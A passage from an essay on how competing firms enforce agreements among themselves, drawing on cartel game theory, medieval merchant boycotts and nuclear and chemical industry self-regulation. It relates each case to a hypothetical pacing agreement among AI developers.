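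An independent total can expose false reports. In the sorbates cartel, members compared the Japanese producers' reports with Japan's published export statistics and found unreported sales. The Japanese producers had no similar way to check the German member, Hoechst. Records of chip sales or data centers' electricity use could provide a similar check if AI developers reported how much computing power they used.

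Some cartels hid individual figures. Producers of isostatic graphite passed a calculator around the table, and each added its sales, so that everyone saw only the total. Each firm could then calculate its own market share without learning anyone else's. AI developers might like this method because it protects commercial secrets, but a total above the combined limit would not show which firm was responsible.

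### A penalty the defector accepts

A firm that owes compensation can refuse to pay and leave the cartel. *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting* (Abreu, 1988) explains why it might instead accept even a very painful penalty. In the paper, an agreement contains one path for normal cooperation and one punishment path for each player. Any breach by a player, however small, triggers that player's punishment path, which restarts from the beginning if the player resists. Abreu called a set of the worst credible punishments an "optimal penal code", and proved that these simple plans can sustain any outcome that more complicated plans can.

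An agreement among three firms therefore needs only four paths, and the firms do not have to match the penalty to each breach. But this version assumes they can see what everyone did. If they sometimes accuse an innocent firm, a severe penalty for every breach becomes more costly.

*Extremal Equilibria of Oligopolistic Supergames* (Abreu, 1986) applied the idea to cartels of identical firms. When every firm receives the same punishment, the best punishment is a "stick" followed by a "carrot". Firms first compete so hard that they all do very badly, then return to cooperation if they all took part in the punishment.

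Suppose A, B and C are sellers in a cartel with the payoffs used earlier: 3 each when they cooperate, 5 for a lone cheat and 1 each under normal competition. They can also start a price war in which each loses 2 per period, though a firm can stay out by not selling and earn 0. After a breach, they fight for one period and then cooperate again. If any firm stays out, they fight again the next period.

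At a discount factor of 0.45, cooperation is worth 3/0.55, or 5.45, to each firm. Grim trigger fails, because a cheat earns 5 now and 1 in every later period, which is worth 5.82. With the price war, cheating is worth

5 + 0.45 × (−2 + 0.45 × 5.45) = 5.20,

so no firm wants to cheat. Taking part in the war is worth −2 + 0.45 × 5.45, or 0.45, while staying out is worth only 0.20, because the firm earns nothing now and has to fight next period. The cheat therefore takes part in its own punishment, and so do the others.

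This plan works for discount factors as low as 0.4, while grim trigger needs at least 0.5. It does better because it uses a punishment that earns firms less than normal competition would. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Application: Implicit Cartels* derives the conditions for this kind of punishment in a cartel whose members choose output. AI developers could punish a defector by lowering prices or cutting off services, but racing harder than usual would be a dangerous punishment.

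But the firms would be tempted to renegotiate, because just before the price war begins, each can expect 0.45 from fighting it and 5.45 from forgiving the cheat and cooperating immediately.

### A penalty the other firms want to collect

A punishment is renegotiation-proof if the firms would not all agree to abandon it when the time came. Farrell and Maskin called an agreement *weakly renegotiation-proof* if it is subgame perfect and never leads to a situation in which everyone would strictly prefer to switch to another that the agreement could produce.

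"Renegotiation in repeated games" states that two sufficiently patient players can sustain an agreement if each can be punished in a way that meets two conditions. The defector must do worse than under cooperation, even if it responds as well as it can to the punishment, and the punisher must do at least as well as under cooperation. Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019), in *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"*, found a mistake in one step of the proof and corrected it using slightly stricter conditions.

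Permanent racing fails the second condition, because the punisher's earnings fall from 3 to 1. B could instead punish A by racing for one period while A holds back, so that A earns 0 and B earns 5. Even if A resisted by racing too, it would earn only 1.

Van Damme (1989), in *Renegotiation-proof equilibria in repeated prisoners' dilemma*, used this kind of penance to sustain cooperation, and Farrell and Maskin generalized the result in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium: Reply* (1989). Treat B and C again as a single firm, B, and suppose the discount factor is 0.9. Permanent cooperation is worth 30 to each firm. If A cheats once, the possible responses have these values:

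| Response in the next period | Value to A, including its gain from cheating | Value to B, from the response onward |
|---|---|---|
| Both firms race forever | 14.0 | 10 |
| B forgives A | 32.0 | 30 |
| A holds back for one period while B races | 29.3 | 32 |
| A pays B 3 and both keep to the limit | 29.3 | 33 |

A gains 2 by cheating if it expects forgiveness, but loses 0.7 if it expects either of the last two responses. B prefers both of those responses to forgiveness, so A cannot persuade B to drop the penalty.

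A also has a reason to accept its period of holding back, which is worth 27 to A when it begins. If A races instead, it earns 1 and faces the same penalty a period later, for a total of only 25.3. For the same reason, A would pay B 3 if B responded to a refusal by immediately demanding the period of holding back.

One period of penance deters A only if B is about 74 percent likely to discover the breach. A longer penance allows weaker monitoring. A would accept up to ten periods, and a penance that long would deter it even if the chance of discovery were only about 11 percent, nearly the same threshold as for permanent racing. In this example, the firms therefore lose very little deterrence by choosing a punishment they would actually carry out.

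The size of the payment matters too. If A returned only its gain of 2 one period later, the payment would cost it 1.8 in today's terms, so cheating would still be profitable. A has to pay at least 2.22, even if B is certain to catch it. Under the steel agreement of 1926, members paid $4 for each ton above their quota, twice what they received for each ton below it, so the fines did more than compensate the others.

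In a pacing agreement, a payment from A to B is a better penalty than a period in which B races, because it harms A equally without requiring anyone to exceed the limit. However, it gives B a reason to accuse A falsely. With three firms, B and C would also have to agree on how to divide the money, and Farrell and Maskin's theorem does not cover the three-firm case.

Weak renegotiation-proofness may also be too weak a test, because the firms might find another credible agreement, outside their original plan, that they all prefer to the punishment. Farrell and Maskin therefore defined a stricter condition, but in some games no agreement meets it. The test may also be too strong, because B might learn from A's breach that A is less patient or less trustworthy than B had thought. B might then refuse to forgive A even if both would gain from renewed cooperation, and ordinary grim trigger would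 deter A better than the theory implies.

### How long cartels last and what ends them

Levenstein and Suslow's *Cartel bargaining and monitoring* divides a cartel's work into agreeing on terms, enforcing them and keeping new competitors out. A cartel that enforces its terms well can still fail at one of the other tasks.

In their 2006 review of earlier research, *What Determines Cartel Success?*, the same two economists reported that cartels lasted about five years on average, though many broke up within a year and some lasted for decades. Cheating ended some cartels, but entry by outsiders and disagreements about how to adjust to new conditions were greater problems.

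The vitamin C cartel of the 1990s shows how difficult it can be to separate failed enforcement from new supply as causes of a cartel's collapse. High prices encouraged Chinese producers to expand, and the cartel's members argued over whether to reduce their own sales or buy the Chinese product. They chose to reduce sales, but the Japanese member, Takeda, complied only after the others threatened to end the cartel. Prices still fell by about a third by 1995, and the cartel had collapsed by 1996 at the latest. Takeda's resistance was a failure of enforcement, but Chinese supply caused the dispute and would have continued to grow even if Takeda had complied immediately.

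Citric acid producers had a similar problem when Chinese output grew and their share of world output fell from 70 percent in 1992 to 52 percent in 1994. They accused one another of cheating and jointly started a price war to win back customers from the Chinese suppliers, but the price war did not stabilize the cartel. The cartel ended in mid-1995, during the American investigation that also ended the lysine cartel, so either Chinese competition or the investigation might have ended it.

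Prosecution clearly ended the lysine cartel. According to a US Department of Justice speech (2000), the FBI secretly taped its meetings with a cooperating witness's help, and ADM pleaded guilty. Most of the vitamin cartels survived until early 1999, when prosecutors were closing in on them. Their members had mostly enforced the quotas but could not protect themselves from an outside authority.

Entry did not always destroy a cartel. When the vitamin B2 producers discovered that Coors, an American firm, had more capacity than they thought, Roche bought half of Coors's capacity. BASF then took part of that purchase from Roche, in proportion to their quotas. Sorbates producers refused to give their technology to potential Chinese competitors. In methionine, another feed additive, one member left and a large outsider entered in the late 1980s. Prices fell by about 30 percent, but by November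 1990 the remaining members had agreed to raise them again.

By holding back, the members of an AI pacing agreement would give outside developers more time to catch up, much as a cartel's high price gives outsiders a chance to sell. Paying a well-funded AI developer to hold back would also be much harder than buying out a small competitor's vitamin production.

Levenstein and Suslow's *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (2011) gives some evidence that compensation works better than retaliation. It examined prosecuted international cartels and separated those ended by antitrust action from those that broke up on their own. Cartels with a compensation scheme were less likely to break up on their own, and cartels that retaliated against suspected cheating were more likely to. Retaliation may not have caused the breakups, because members may have retaliated more in cartels that were already failing.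 But the difference fits the theory, since a member that receives compensation gains from continuing the cartel, while a price war costs every member money.

All these studies have a selection problem. Harrington warns that the cartels authorities catch may be the less effective ones, that authorities may prefer easy cases, and that his evidence comes mainly from the prosecution. Long-lived cartels may also be more likely to be caught. If authorities had a 10 percent chance of discovering an active cartel each year, they would catch 65 percent of the cartels that would otherwise last ten years, but only 10 percent of those that would last one. The average duration in court records could therefore be higher or lower than the average for all cartels. The records may also make compensation look more reliable than it was, because a cartel that broke up in its first year over an unpaid debt would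 probably never have reached a court.

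## Medieval merchants and the boycotts their members wanted to break

A railroad that joined a price war at least defended its own traffic. A firm that joins a boycott gives up business with the target and usually gets nothing directly in return, so it would rather leave the boycotting to others. This second-order free riding can also be profitable. Suppose B and C agree to stop selling cloud computing to A after A breaks the limit. Once B has stopped, C is A's only remaining supplier, and A will pay C more than before. The more firms join a boycott, the more the target will offer to anyone who breaks it. The free riders in Fehr and Gächter's experiments could not pay other students not to punish them.

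Medieval merchants met this problem when they boycotted rulers who mistreated them. A ruler who wanted foreign trade would promise to protect visiting merchants, but once they arrived he could seize their goods or let his subjects rob them. Attacking a distant port was usually too risky, so the merchants mainly retaliated by staying away. Around 1050, the Muslim ruler of Sicily charged a group of Jewish traders a 10 percent tariff instead of the 5 percent that Islamic law specified. They diverted their goods to Tunisia, and after a year he withdrew the increase. That tariff hurt the whole group, but a ruler could also mistreat a few merchants and leave the rest alone.

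### Why one merchant's threat was too weak

*Coordination, Commitment, and Enforcement* (Greif, Milgrom and Weingast, 1994) uses a repeated game to explain why merchants formed guilds to deal with such rulers. Greif's later book chapter, *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State*, details the model and the historical evidence.

In the model, a city collects a toll on trade and spends part of it protecting merchants. The city can save money by withholding protection from some of them. The value of trade rises with the number of merchants up to an efficient level, at which one more merchant adds nothing.

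Suppose trade at that level is worth 100 a year, and the city takes a 10 percent toll and spends 8 percent on protection, so it keeps 2. With a discount factor of 0.9, its future profits are worth 18 today. If only a share x of the merchants come, trade is worth 100(2x − x²).

If the city cheats 1 percent of the merchants, it saves 0.08 immediately. If those merchants never return, trade falls only from 100 to 99.99, and the city loses less than 0.002 in present value. At the efficient level of trade, the last merchant's trade is worth nothing to the city, so even a very patient city can always profit by cheating a small enough group.

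Spreading the news of cheating strengthens a boycott, but the boycott still fails at the efficient level of trade if the number of merchants who join is only proportional to the number cheated. Suppose ten merchants stay away for every one the city cheats. If the city cheats one merchant in a thousand, it saves 0.008 and loses less than 0.002.

A guild can instead announce an embargo to every merchant. If they all obey, the city loses the whole 18, whereas cheating everyone would save it only 8. Writing t for the toll rate, c for the cost of protection and δ for the discount factor, the threat is large enough when

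c ≤ δ(t − c)/(1 − δ).

Getting merchants to obey an embargo is difficult. In one equilibrium of the model, they stay away because they expect the city to cheat anyone who comes during the embargo. The city would cheat them because it expects the embargo to continue whatever it does. *Securing Property Rights* rejects this as implausible, since a city desperate for trade would be more likely to welcome a merchant who broke the embargo.

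The city's welcome would also be believable. When few merchants come, each one's business matters to the city, so a merchant can protect himself by threatening to leave. In the example:

| Share of merchants still trading | Value of the city's trade, compared with normal | Trade per merchant, compared with normal | Lowest toll at which the city would still protect them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19% | 190% | 8.9% |
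| 33% | 56% | 167% | 9.1% |
| 71% | 92% | 129% | 10% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | No toll is high enough |

The first merchants to break the embargo could do almost twice their usual business and pay a lower toll. At the normal toll, up to 71 percent of the merchants could trade safely during the embargo. If that many did, the embargo would cost the city only about 1.5 in present value, while cheating a quarter of the merchants would save it 2. The city would therefore cheat them even if it knew that the guild would announce an embargo.

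Defectors can weaken a boycott by a few large firms just as badly. If three suppliers of equal size agreed to cut off an AI developer but one kept selling to it, the developer could lose much less than two-thirds of the value it gets from its supplies, because it would give up its least valuable uses first.

### How guilds punished members who broke ranks

The solution in the model is a guild that can force its members to obey. Real guilds often had this power because they controlled valuable privileges at home, such as exclusive rights to retail trade and exemption from tolls. A merchant who broke an embargo to profit from a foreign city could therefore lose his living at home.

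Flemish rules of 1240 banned a disobedient merchant from selling, lodging or eating with the others, and fined anyone who ignored the ban 5 shillings. The fine punished merchants who failed to punish, as in the chain of punishments that Fudenberg and Maskin examined, but here the chain could be short because the guild could collect the fine.

Genoa's city government did the same job for its merchants. After the ruler of Tabriz, in Persia, confiscated Genoese goods in 1340, Genoa banned trade with the city. In 1343 the Genoese merchant Tommaso Gentile fell ill on his way to China and took the shortest way home, through Tabriz. His father had to explain this to the board of overseas trade, which acquitted Gentile because illness had forced him to go that way and he had carried no goods.

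*Coordination, Compensation and the Expansion of Trade* (von der Fehr and Harbord, 2011) disputes the need for such enforcement. It reformulates the guilds' strategies and concludes that a guild had to be able to restrict its membership but did not have to punish members who broke embargoes. The example above suggests one way restricting numbers can help. If only 71 percent of the merchants were allowed to trade, each could protect himself by threatening to leave, at the cost of 8 percent of the value of trade. But the guilds' rules show that they at least thought they needed to penalize their own members.

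### The embargoes of Norway and Bruges

German merchants came from many small towns, which made a joint boycott harder to organize. In foreign ports they belonged to a *Kontor*, a local office that represented all the Germans there. The Kontor in Bruges, the main trading city of Flanders, could call for a boycott, but it had no power over merchants in their home towns.

In 1280 the Germans and most of the other foreign merchants left Bruges for nearby Aardenburg because they were repeatedly mistreated. After two years Bruges agreed to better terms and they returned. The city then kept its promises to the well-organized Italians and Spaniards but not to the Germans. *Securing Property Rights* attributes the difference to the Kontor's weakness, since Bruges could expect other German traders to come even if those in the Kontor left again.

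The German towns found a stronger penalty during their embargo of Norway, where Bergen was the main port for German trade. In 1284, after Norwegians plundered a German ship, Lübeck and other towns banned exports of grain, flour, vegetables and beer to Norway and stationed ships in the Danish straits to stop smugglers. A chronicler reported that the resulting famine forced the Norwegians to make amends.

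Bremen refused to join the embargo, and the other towns expelled its merchants from every German Kontor. According to *Bremen's trade with the North Atlantic, c. 1400–1700* (Hofmeister, 2019), Bremen had sided with the Norwegian king, and it played little part in the trade of the Bergen Kontor for the next two centuries. In 1292 the king granted Bremen's citizens a reduced tax on herring fishing. This may have been a reward for the city's support, but Norwegian kings had been granting Bremen privileges since 1279, before the embargo. The expulsion's effect on Bremen is also unclear, because no surviving records measure its direct trade with Bergen.

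From 1307 to 1309 the Germans boycotted Bruges again, this time without the other foreign merchants. Bruges gave in and kept the new agreement, and Flemish trade grew for the next fifty years. The German towns' new ability to discipline one another plausibly explains the better result, though one success after one failure is weak evidence.

A more direct test came in 1358, after Bruges refused to compensate German merchants for losses in Flanders during the war between England and France. The towns, by then organized as the Hanseatic League, declared an embargo and threatened to permanently exclude any town or merchant that broke it. Bruges responded as the model predicts, by offering trading privileges to individual towns. Kampen, which did not belong to the League, accepted, but Cologne, a member, refused. Bruges came to terms in 1360 and granted the Germans privileges detailed enough to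 prevent one-sided interpretations.

Cologne may have had other reasons to refuse, but the contrast with Kampen fits the theory, because only Cologne had a membership to lose. The outcome also shows that an embargo can succeed even when outsiders break it, if those outsiders are small enough.

A Hanseatic merchant was governed by his own town, but the towns had to discipline one another, which makes them a closer parallel to rival AI developers. Expelling Bremen probably did little harm to Lübeck, which dominated the Bergen trade and then faced one less competitor there. The punishers therefore had little reason to cancel the penalty, as with the payments that cartel members collected from one another. An association of AI developers could also punish members by expelling them if membership brought something valuable, such as shared warnings about security threats.

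A penalty that removes a competitor is also easy to abuse. Once the League had secured its members' rights, it used its power to crush other groups of traders, whether or not they were more efficient. Modern competition law restricts many group boycotts partly because of this danger.

### When avoiding a cheater is in each merchant's interest

The Maghribi traders, who boycotted Sicily around 1050, were Jewish merchants with roots in North Africa who traded across the Muslim Mediterranean. Greif argued in *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade* (1989) and *Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade* (1993) that they could punish cheating without the power a guild has over its members.

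A Maghribi merchant in Egypt might send goods to an agent in Sicily, who could steal the proceeds or lie about the price. In Greif's account, merchants shared news about agents in their letters, and an agent who cheated one merchant could expect to lose work from the others. The others had lost nothing themselves, so they needed a reason to turn away an agent who might be useful to them.

Greif (2012) explains that reason in *The Maghribi traders*. Suppose an agent has a discount factor of 0.9 and could steal 10 in any year instead of collecting his wage. Each year, his job has a 20 percent chance of ending for reasons unrelated to his conduct, such as the merchant's bankruptcy. When a job ends this way, an honest agent finds another immediately, but a known cheater does not.

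An agent with a clean record who earns 1 a year can expect wages worth 10 today, so a wage of 1 is just enough to keep him honest. If a known cheater finds one merchant willing to hire him, he earns wages only until that job ends by chance. A wage of 1 is then worth only about 3.6 to him, and the merchant would have to pay 2.8 to keep him honest. At any lower wage he would steal again, because other merchants already refuse to hire him.

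The merchant therefore avoids the cheater to save money. He does not have to be angry, and in Greif's model nobody retaliates against a merchant who hires a known cheater. As long as an honest agent is available at the lower wage, punishing the cheater costs the merchant nothing, so he has no reason to leave the punishment to others (second-order free riding).

This depends on what merchants expect of one another. If each thought the others would forgive the cheater, he would have as much to lose as any other agent and would cost no more to hire. It also depends on jobs sometimes ending by chance. If they never did, a wage of 1 would keep either agent honest, and a merchant would gain nothing by turning the cheater away.

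A boycott thus gave a city more reason to treat its few remaining merchants well, but gave a shunned agent less reason to be honest with his one remaining employer. A boycotted AI developer, A, could be in either position. If A depends on C for computing power, A will want to treat C well, and C can safely break the boycott. If C would instead have to trust A with unpublished research, and A expects no other partners in future, C has a selfish reason to refuse to deal with A.

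### The dispute over courts

Edwards and Ogilvie (2011) rejected Greif's account in *Contract enforcement, institutions, and social capital*. They argued that none of his examples showed a coalition punishing a cheater, and that the Maghribi traders used the legal system to enforce agreements with overseas agents. But they accepted that some of the traders formed a web of trusted associates, which helped with informal enforcement.

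The evidence comes mainly from the Cairo Geniza, a store of old papers that a synagogue in Fustat, now part of Cairo, kept because they might contain the name of God. One disputed letter is from Abūn ben Sadaqa, a trader in Jerusalem accused of embezzling a Maghribi elder's money. He complained that a former business associate was ashamed to receive his letters. In another letter he wrote that nobody in the region would go into partnership.

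Edwards and Ogilvie argued that Abūn's accusers had taken him to court and that damage to his reputation merely supplemented the legal process. Greif replied that they had relied on a misleading translation. The original word, *majlis*, can mean any place where people gather, and the usual term for a Jewish court was different. A court could also meet in a majlis, so the word alone does not show whether the accusers went to court. But Abūn's complaints are good evidence that people avoided him even when he had not cheated them.

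Another case, from about 1040, involves both reputation and a court. Ya'qūb, a merchant in Fustat, accused his Tunisian agent Yaḥyā of keeping the proceeds of a sale, and people who owed Yaḥyā money then refused to pay him. Edwards and Ogilvie linked the refusal to a separate legal claim and noted that the debts belonged to the estate of Yaḥyā's father. Greif answered that both documents concerned the same dispute and that Yaḥyā was responsible for his father's obligations.

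Ya'qūb had appealed to the court several times without success. He threatened to publicize Yaḥyā's conduct in Jewish communities as far away as Jerusalem unless the court settled the matter. Yaḥyā promised to obey the court and wanted it to clear his name. The leader of North Africa's Jews reassured him that people remembered Ya'qūb's earlier false claims. A merchant who made false accusations could therefore damage his own reputation, and that risk may have protected innocent agents.

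The two sides also disagree about how often the traders went to court. Greif found at most four disputes between Maghribi merchants and their agents among the legal cases Edwards and Ogilvie cited, and none had reached a Muslim court. In one collection of 745 documents, he counted at most six court records that might concern trade disputes. Edwards and Ogilvie objected that the Geniza would miss many cases from Muslim courts, which kept their records in Arabic script. Greif replied that it contains many papers in Arabic script, including some about lawsuits over other matters.

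Greif acknowledges that a small number of lawsuits is weak evidence for either side, because a court that deters cheating may hear few cases. His evidence about the courts' powers is more useful. The Jewish court could not force anyone to stand trial and had few penalties of its own. In 1085 one trader was only beginning legal action against a partner who had avoided giving him accounts or paying him since about 1075. A court this slow would probably not have deterred a dishonest agent by itself.

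The documents are good evidence that Maghribi traders punished people who had cheated someone else, but not that this would have been enough without courts. If Greif is right, rivals can enforce an agreement without an outside authority when news of cheating spreads easily and each has a selfish reason to avoid a cheater. But if informal penalties worked because traders could also go to court, as Edwards and Ogilvie argue, AI developers without that option should expect less from a boycott.

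Even in Greif's account, courts made misconduct public, helped define what counted as cheating and settled simple debts. Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, similarly argue that private judges can make reputation effective among traders who know little about one another's past conduct. An independent monitor could do some of this for AI developers, but C might still profit by selling to A after the monitor reported a breach.

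## Nuclear operators and chemical makers that policed themselves after disasters

Maghribi merchants avoided dishonest agents to protect their own goods. In some industries, firms also have a reason to act against a firm that hasn't harmed them, because an accident at one plant can turn the public and the government against them all. After a reactor accident damaged fuel at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in 1979, American nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and five years later the American chemical industry's trade association adopted a safety program called Responsible Care.

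*Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) describes the nuclear industry's self-regulation as a surprising success. Responsible Care, the chemical industry's program, did much worse, although chemical companies also feared being blamed for one another's accidents. Forcing a careless member to run its plants better makes everyone safer, whereas punishment in Fudenberg and Koh's model makes a shared disaster more likely.

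### Inspections, grades and incident reports

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) describes its methods in a chapter of the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, which the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, published in May 2026. INPO's 22 members include every company with a license to build or run a commercial nuclear plant in the United States. Their dues pay most of its budget of about $110 million. It has about 375 staff, some on loan from the utilities for 18 to 24 months.

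INPO inspectors visit each plant about every two years. They examine maintenance and training, watch operators handle simulated emergencies, and judge how well managers lead the plant. They report to the utility's chief executive and score the plant from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). INPO keeps its reports confidential so that plant staff will speak frankly. But it also grades all the plants at a conference of the utilities' chief executives, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report*, so an executive with a bad plant has to face colleagues who know it.

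Members must also report incidents to INPO, the most urgent within six business days. INPO looks for lessons and shares them with the other plants. Every member must act on the recommendations in INPO's two most serious kinds of report, and inspectors check on later visits whether the recommendations have worked.

If a utility ignores INPO's criticism, INPO's chief executive raises it with the utility's chief executive and then with its board of directors. If that fails, INPO can suspend the utility's membership.

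An example shows why the utilities needed a permanent institute. Suppose there are 25 of them, and an accident at any plant would cost each of the other 24 1,000 units of money through public anger and new rules. One badly run plant adds one percentage point to the yearly chance of an accident. Each of the others then expects to lose an extra 10 units a year, or 240 between them. If inspecting the plant and making it improve costs 60 a year, the group gains by doing it, but a utility that did it alone would spend 60 to save 10.

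A shared reputation therefore does not remove second-order free riding. If the 24 utilities split the cost through dues, each spends 2.5 to save 10. They also commit the money before anyone knows which plant will do badly, and none has to confront a colleague alone. But dues pay only for the inspectors, so INPO still needs a penalty that a careless utility fears.

### Two years of warnings at Peach Bottom

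In January 1988, INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote to the board of the Philadelphia Electric Company about the recent history of the two reactors it ran at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania. The company's president, Austin (1988), forwarded the letter to the NRC.

According to Pate, INPO's inspectors found clear signs of decline in December 1984 and told the company's two top executives. Many of the problems had appeared in earlier inspections. The inspectors returned a year later, sooner than usual, and gave the plant a rating of 5. The executives were so defensive that INPO sent the chief executive a special letter.

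In April 1986 Pate met both men privately about a control rod error that operators had made the month before. Similar errors had already happened at other plants, but Peach Bottom had not used the industry's incident reports or properly trained its operators on those errors.

The regulator had no more success at first. According to the NRC, it fined the company $200,000 in June 1986 for a series of operator errors, after three earlier penalties in 1983 and 1984. That November the NRC's chairman met privately with the chief executive. At its next inspection, INPO found some improvement and raised the plant's score to 4.

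The company had meanwhile hired six engineers from General Electric to work alongside the operators and make them more professional. The engineers told managers what they saw, and when that failed they went to the NRC. On March 31, 1987, after reports that operators were sleeping on shift, the NRC ordered both reactors to shut down. According to the NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988), the agency no longer had reasonable assurance that the company would run them safely.

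INPO had therefore known about the poor management for 27 months before the shutdown. Faster detection would have helped less than a stronger penalty, because the company's executives had grown used to private criticism and low scores.

Pate thought the operators resented the six engineers and probably behaved worse because of them. AI companies could have the same trouble with the embedded outside evaluators that Fudenberg and Koh suggest. Yet the engineers reported the matter to the regulator, and inspectors who visited once a year could easily have missed what happened during a night shift.

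### How the company's leaders lost their jobs

After the shutdown, INPO formed a five-person industry panel to advise on the plant's recovery. The company sent the NRC a recovery plan in August without properly consulting the panel. Pate warned a board committee that the plan might well satisfy the NRC but that nothing fundamental had changed at headquarters.

In September the executives told the NRC's commissioners that the problems were mainly at the plant. The commission's chairman publicly rebuked them. A spokesman quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987) called it the strongest rebuke he had ever heard from the chairman. INPO lowered the plant's score to 5 again. When its inspectors presented their findings in October, the chief executive asked, in effect, why they were telling him about all these problems when the company had just reorganized.

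The company also refused at first to let INPO see the interviews from its internal investigation, but agreed in December after Pate insisted. Interviewees described operators playing video games on shift and one occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep.

In his letter of January 11, 1988, Pate blamed headquarters. He wrote that the company had removed supervisors and operators from their jobs, but that apparently nobody in the corporate organization had faced consequences. INPO asked the company to send the letter to all its directors, its insurer, the plant's co-owners and the NRC's most senior officials.

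Austin forwarded INPO's letter to the NRC on January 29, saying he believed it raised no new substantive issues. On February 2 the company announced his early retirement. In *Peach Bottom Atomic Power Station Status Report*, NRC section chief Linville (1988) described the retirement as a response to the letter.

In March the Philadelphia Electric Company named a new president and a new head of its nuclear operations, and its chief executive, James Everett, announced that he would retire in April. INPO's victory was incomplete, because Everett would stay on the board and chair its executive committee (Philadelphia Electric Company, 1988).

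The letter led to a resignation within three weeks, after three years of private pressure had failed to do so. It reached the board when the reactors had been shut for nine months and could not restart without the NRC's permission. Three Mile Island Alert, a campaign group, reported that the shutdown had cost the company $58 million by that January, about 290 times the 1986 fine. Much of the letter's effect must have come from the regulator.

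INPO still made its own contribution by telling the directors that their executives were the problem and giving them evidence from inside the company. The NRC might eventually have forced the same change, since it had also rejected the claim that only the plant was at fault. It later wrote that the company produced a comprehensive response only in April 1988, after considerable prodding from the NRC and other outside organizations. INPO probably brought about the change of leadership sooner than the NRC would have, but it probably could not have done so without the shutdown.

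### What the regulator and the insurer added

In the mid-1980s the NRC left the assessment of plant management largely to INPO, according to Understanding Society's *Organizational factors and nuclear power plant safety* (2022), which draws on the work of the NRC's historian, Thomas Wellock. The utilities resisted having government inspectors judge their managers, and the NRC never found satisfactory measures of management to fit into its numerical risk models. INPO's inspectors could make such judgments in confidence, which the NRC could not, but only the NRC could close a plant.

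This arrangement works only if the body that knows about a problem tells the one that can punish. INPO's policy now requires it to make sure the NRC learns of any breach of federal rules that INPO discovers and the utility does not report. INPO has rarely needed this threat. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, counted two occasions when INPO had chosen to reveal its own assessment to the NRC, one of which led to a shutdown.

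A regulator that relies on an industry's own inspectors may also become less watchful. This division of labor did not prevent a near-accident in 2002 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where investigators found serious failures by executives, managers, operators and inspectors.

The utilities' joint insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, provides a milder penalty. It receives INPO's inspection reports, and a plant's results affect what its owner pays for insurance. Unlike merchants who joined a boycott, utilities give up no business when they impose a higher premium. Because the utilities insure one another, charging the riskiest member more also protects the others' money. An insurer that demands inspection reports also gives utilities a financial reason to stay in INPO.

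At Peach Bottom, though, the insurer apparently made little difference. In November 1984, just before the first bad inspection report, the company authorized INPO to send the insurer every report, yet management did not change until 1988. Higher premiums may have added to the pressure, but they were clearly not decisive.

INPO points to record performance as evidence that its system works. Half of American plants now produce more than about 93 percent of their maximum possible output, and workers' radiation doses are close to their lowest ever. These figures cannot be used to separate INPO's influence from the NRC's, because both have overseen every plant for more than four decades.

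### A chemical safety code with no penalty

The chemical industry had a similar reason to police itself. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favorable opinion of it fell from 30 to 14 percent. In industry polls, most people did not distinguish between chemical companies unless they lived within a few miles of a plant. Nash studied trade associations' environmental codes and found them only in industries that the public considered dangerous, untrustworthy or unable to control themselves.

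The Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose members made most of the industry's output, adopted Responsible Care in October 1989. Every member had to accept ten principles and six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices on matters such as pollution, plant safety and emergency planning. The codes specified procedures but set no targets for results. For example, the pollution code required members to keep reducing waste, so a company could arguably comply by using less office paper.

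Members assessed their own progress each year and sent the association a report signed by the chief executive. No outsider had to check the report. The association could in theory expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so when King and Lenox wrote their paper. Instead, it held meetings where the leading companies could embarrass the laggards, and it offered help to companies that seemed slow. One of its directors described the method as a velvet glove without an iron fist. The lack of stronger penalties was partly due to antitrust law, which often limits how far competitors can go in penalizing one another.

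Without a penalty, a company with a poor record could join to look as responsible as the other members, and a member could relax its efforts because outsiders would have trouble telling it from a conscientious one. After an accident, that member could cite its membership as evidence that it had followed accepted practice. *Policing Pollution* (Cunningham 1994), a study for an Australian research council, also identified collective-action problems in the program.

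### Members that improved more slowly than non-members

King and Lenox tested the program using the toxic emissions reports that American factories must file. Their sample covered 3,606 chemical plants, owned by about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. Of these firms, 130 belonged to the program in 1990 and 160 by 1996, and members owned about a third of the plants.

The records cover substances ranging from war gases to food coloring, so King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally emit in a given year, and scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that estimate. A firm's score was the average of its plants' scores, weighted by plant size.

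Members were larger and better known than other firms, and they polluted more than non-members of similar size in the same lines of business. After 1990 members' scores also improved more slowly than non-members', by about a ninth of the usual year-to-year variation in a firm's improvement. This gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox allowed for permanent differences between firms, but that test depends on the relatively few firms that joined or left during the period.

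King and Lenox also compared progress before and after the program began. For this they used the yearly percentage fall in each firm's or plant's total toxic emissions. Their estimates imply that these yearly reductions grew by the following amounts from 1990:

| What they compared | Non-members, percentage points | Members, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | 10.8 | 1.7 |
| Firms, allowing for permanent differences | 11.9 | 1.1 |
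| Plants | 13.1 | 5.7 |
| Plants, allowing for permanent differences | 19.3 | 10.7 |

In all four versions, members improved less than non-members, and the difference was statistically significant. But total emissions also depend on how much a firm produces, so faster growth among members could explain part of the difference.

The study gives good evidence that Responsible Care did not make its members cut emissions faster than their competitors, but much weaker evidence that the program made them worse. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier. The program may also have drawn campaigners' and regulators' attention to non-members, and so reduced pollution mainly at those firms. It may also have prevented accidents, which the study did not measure.

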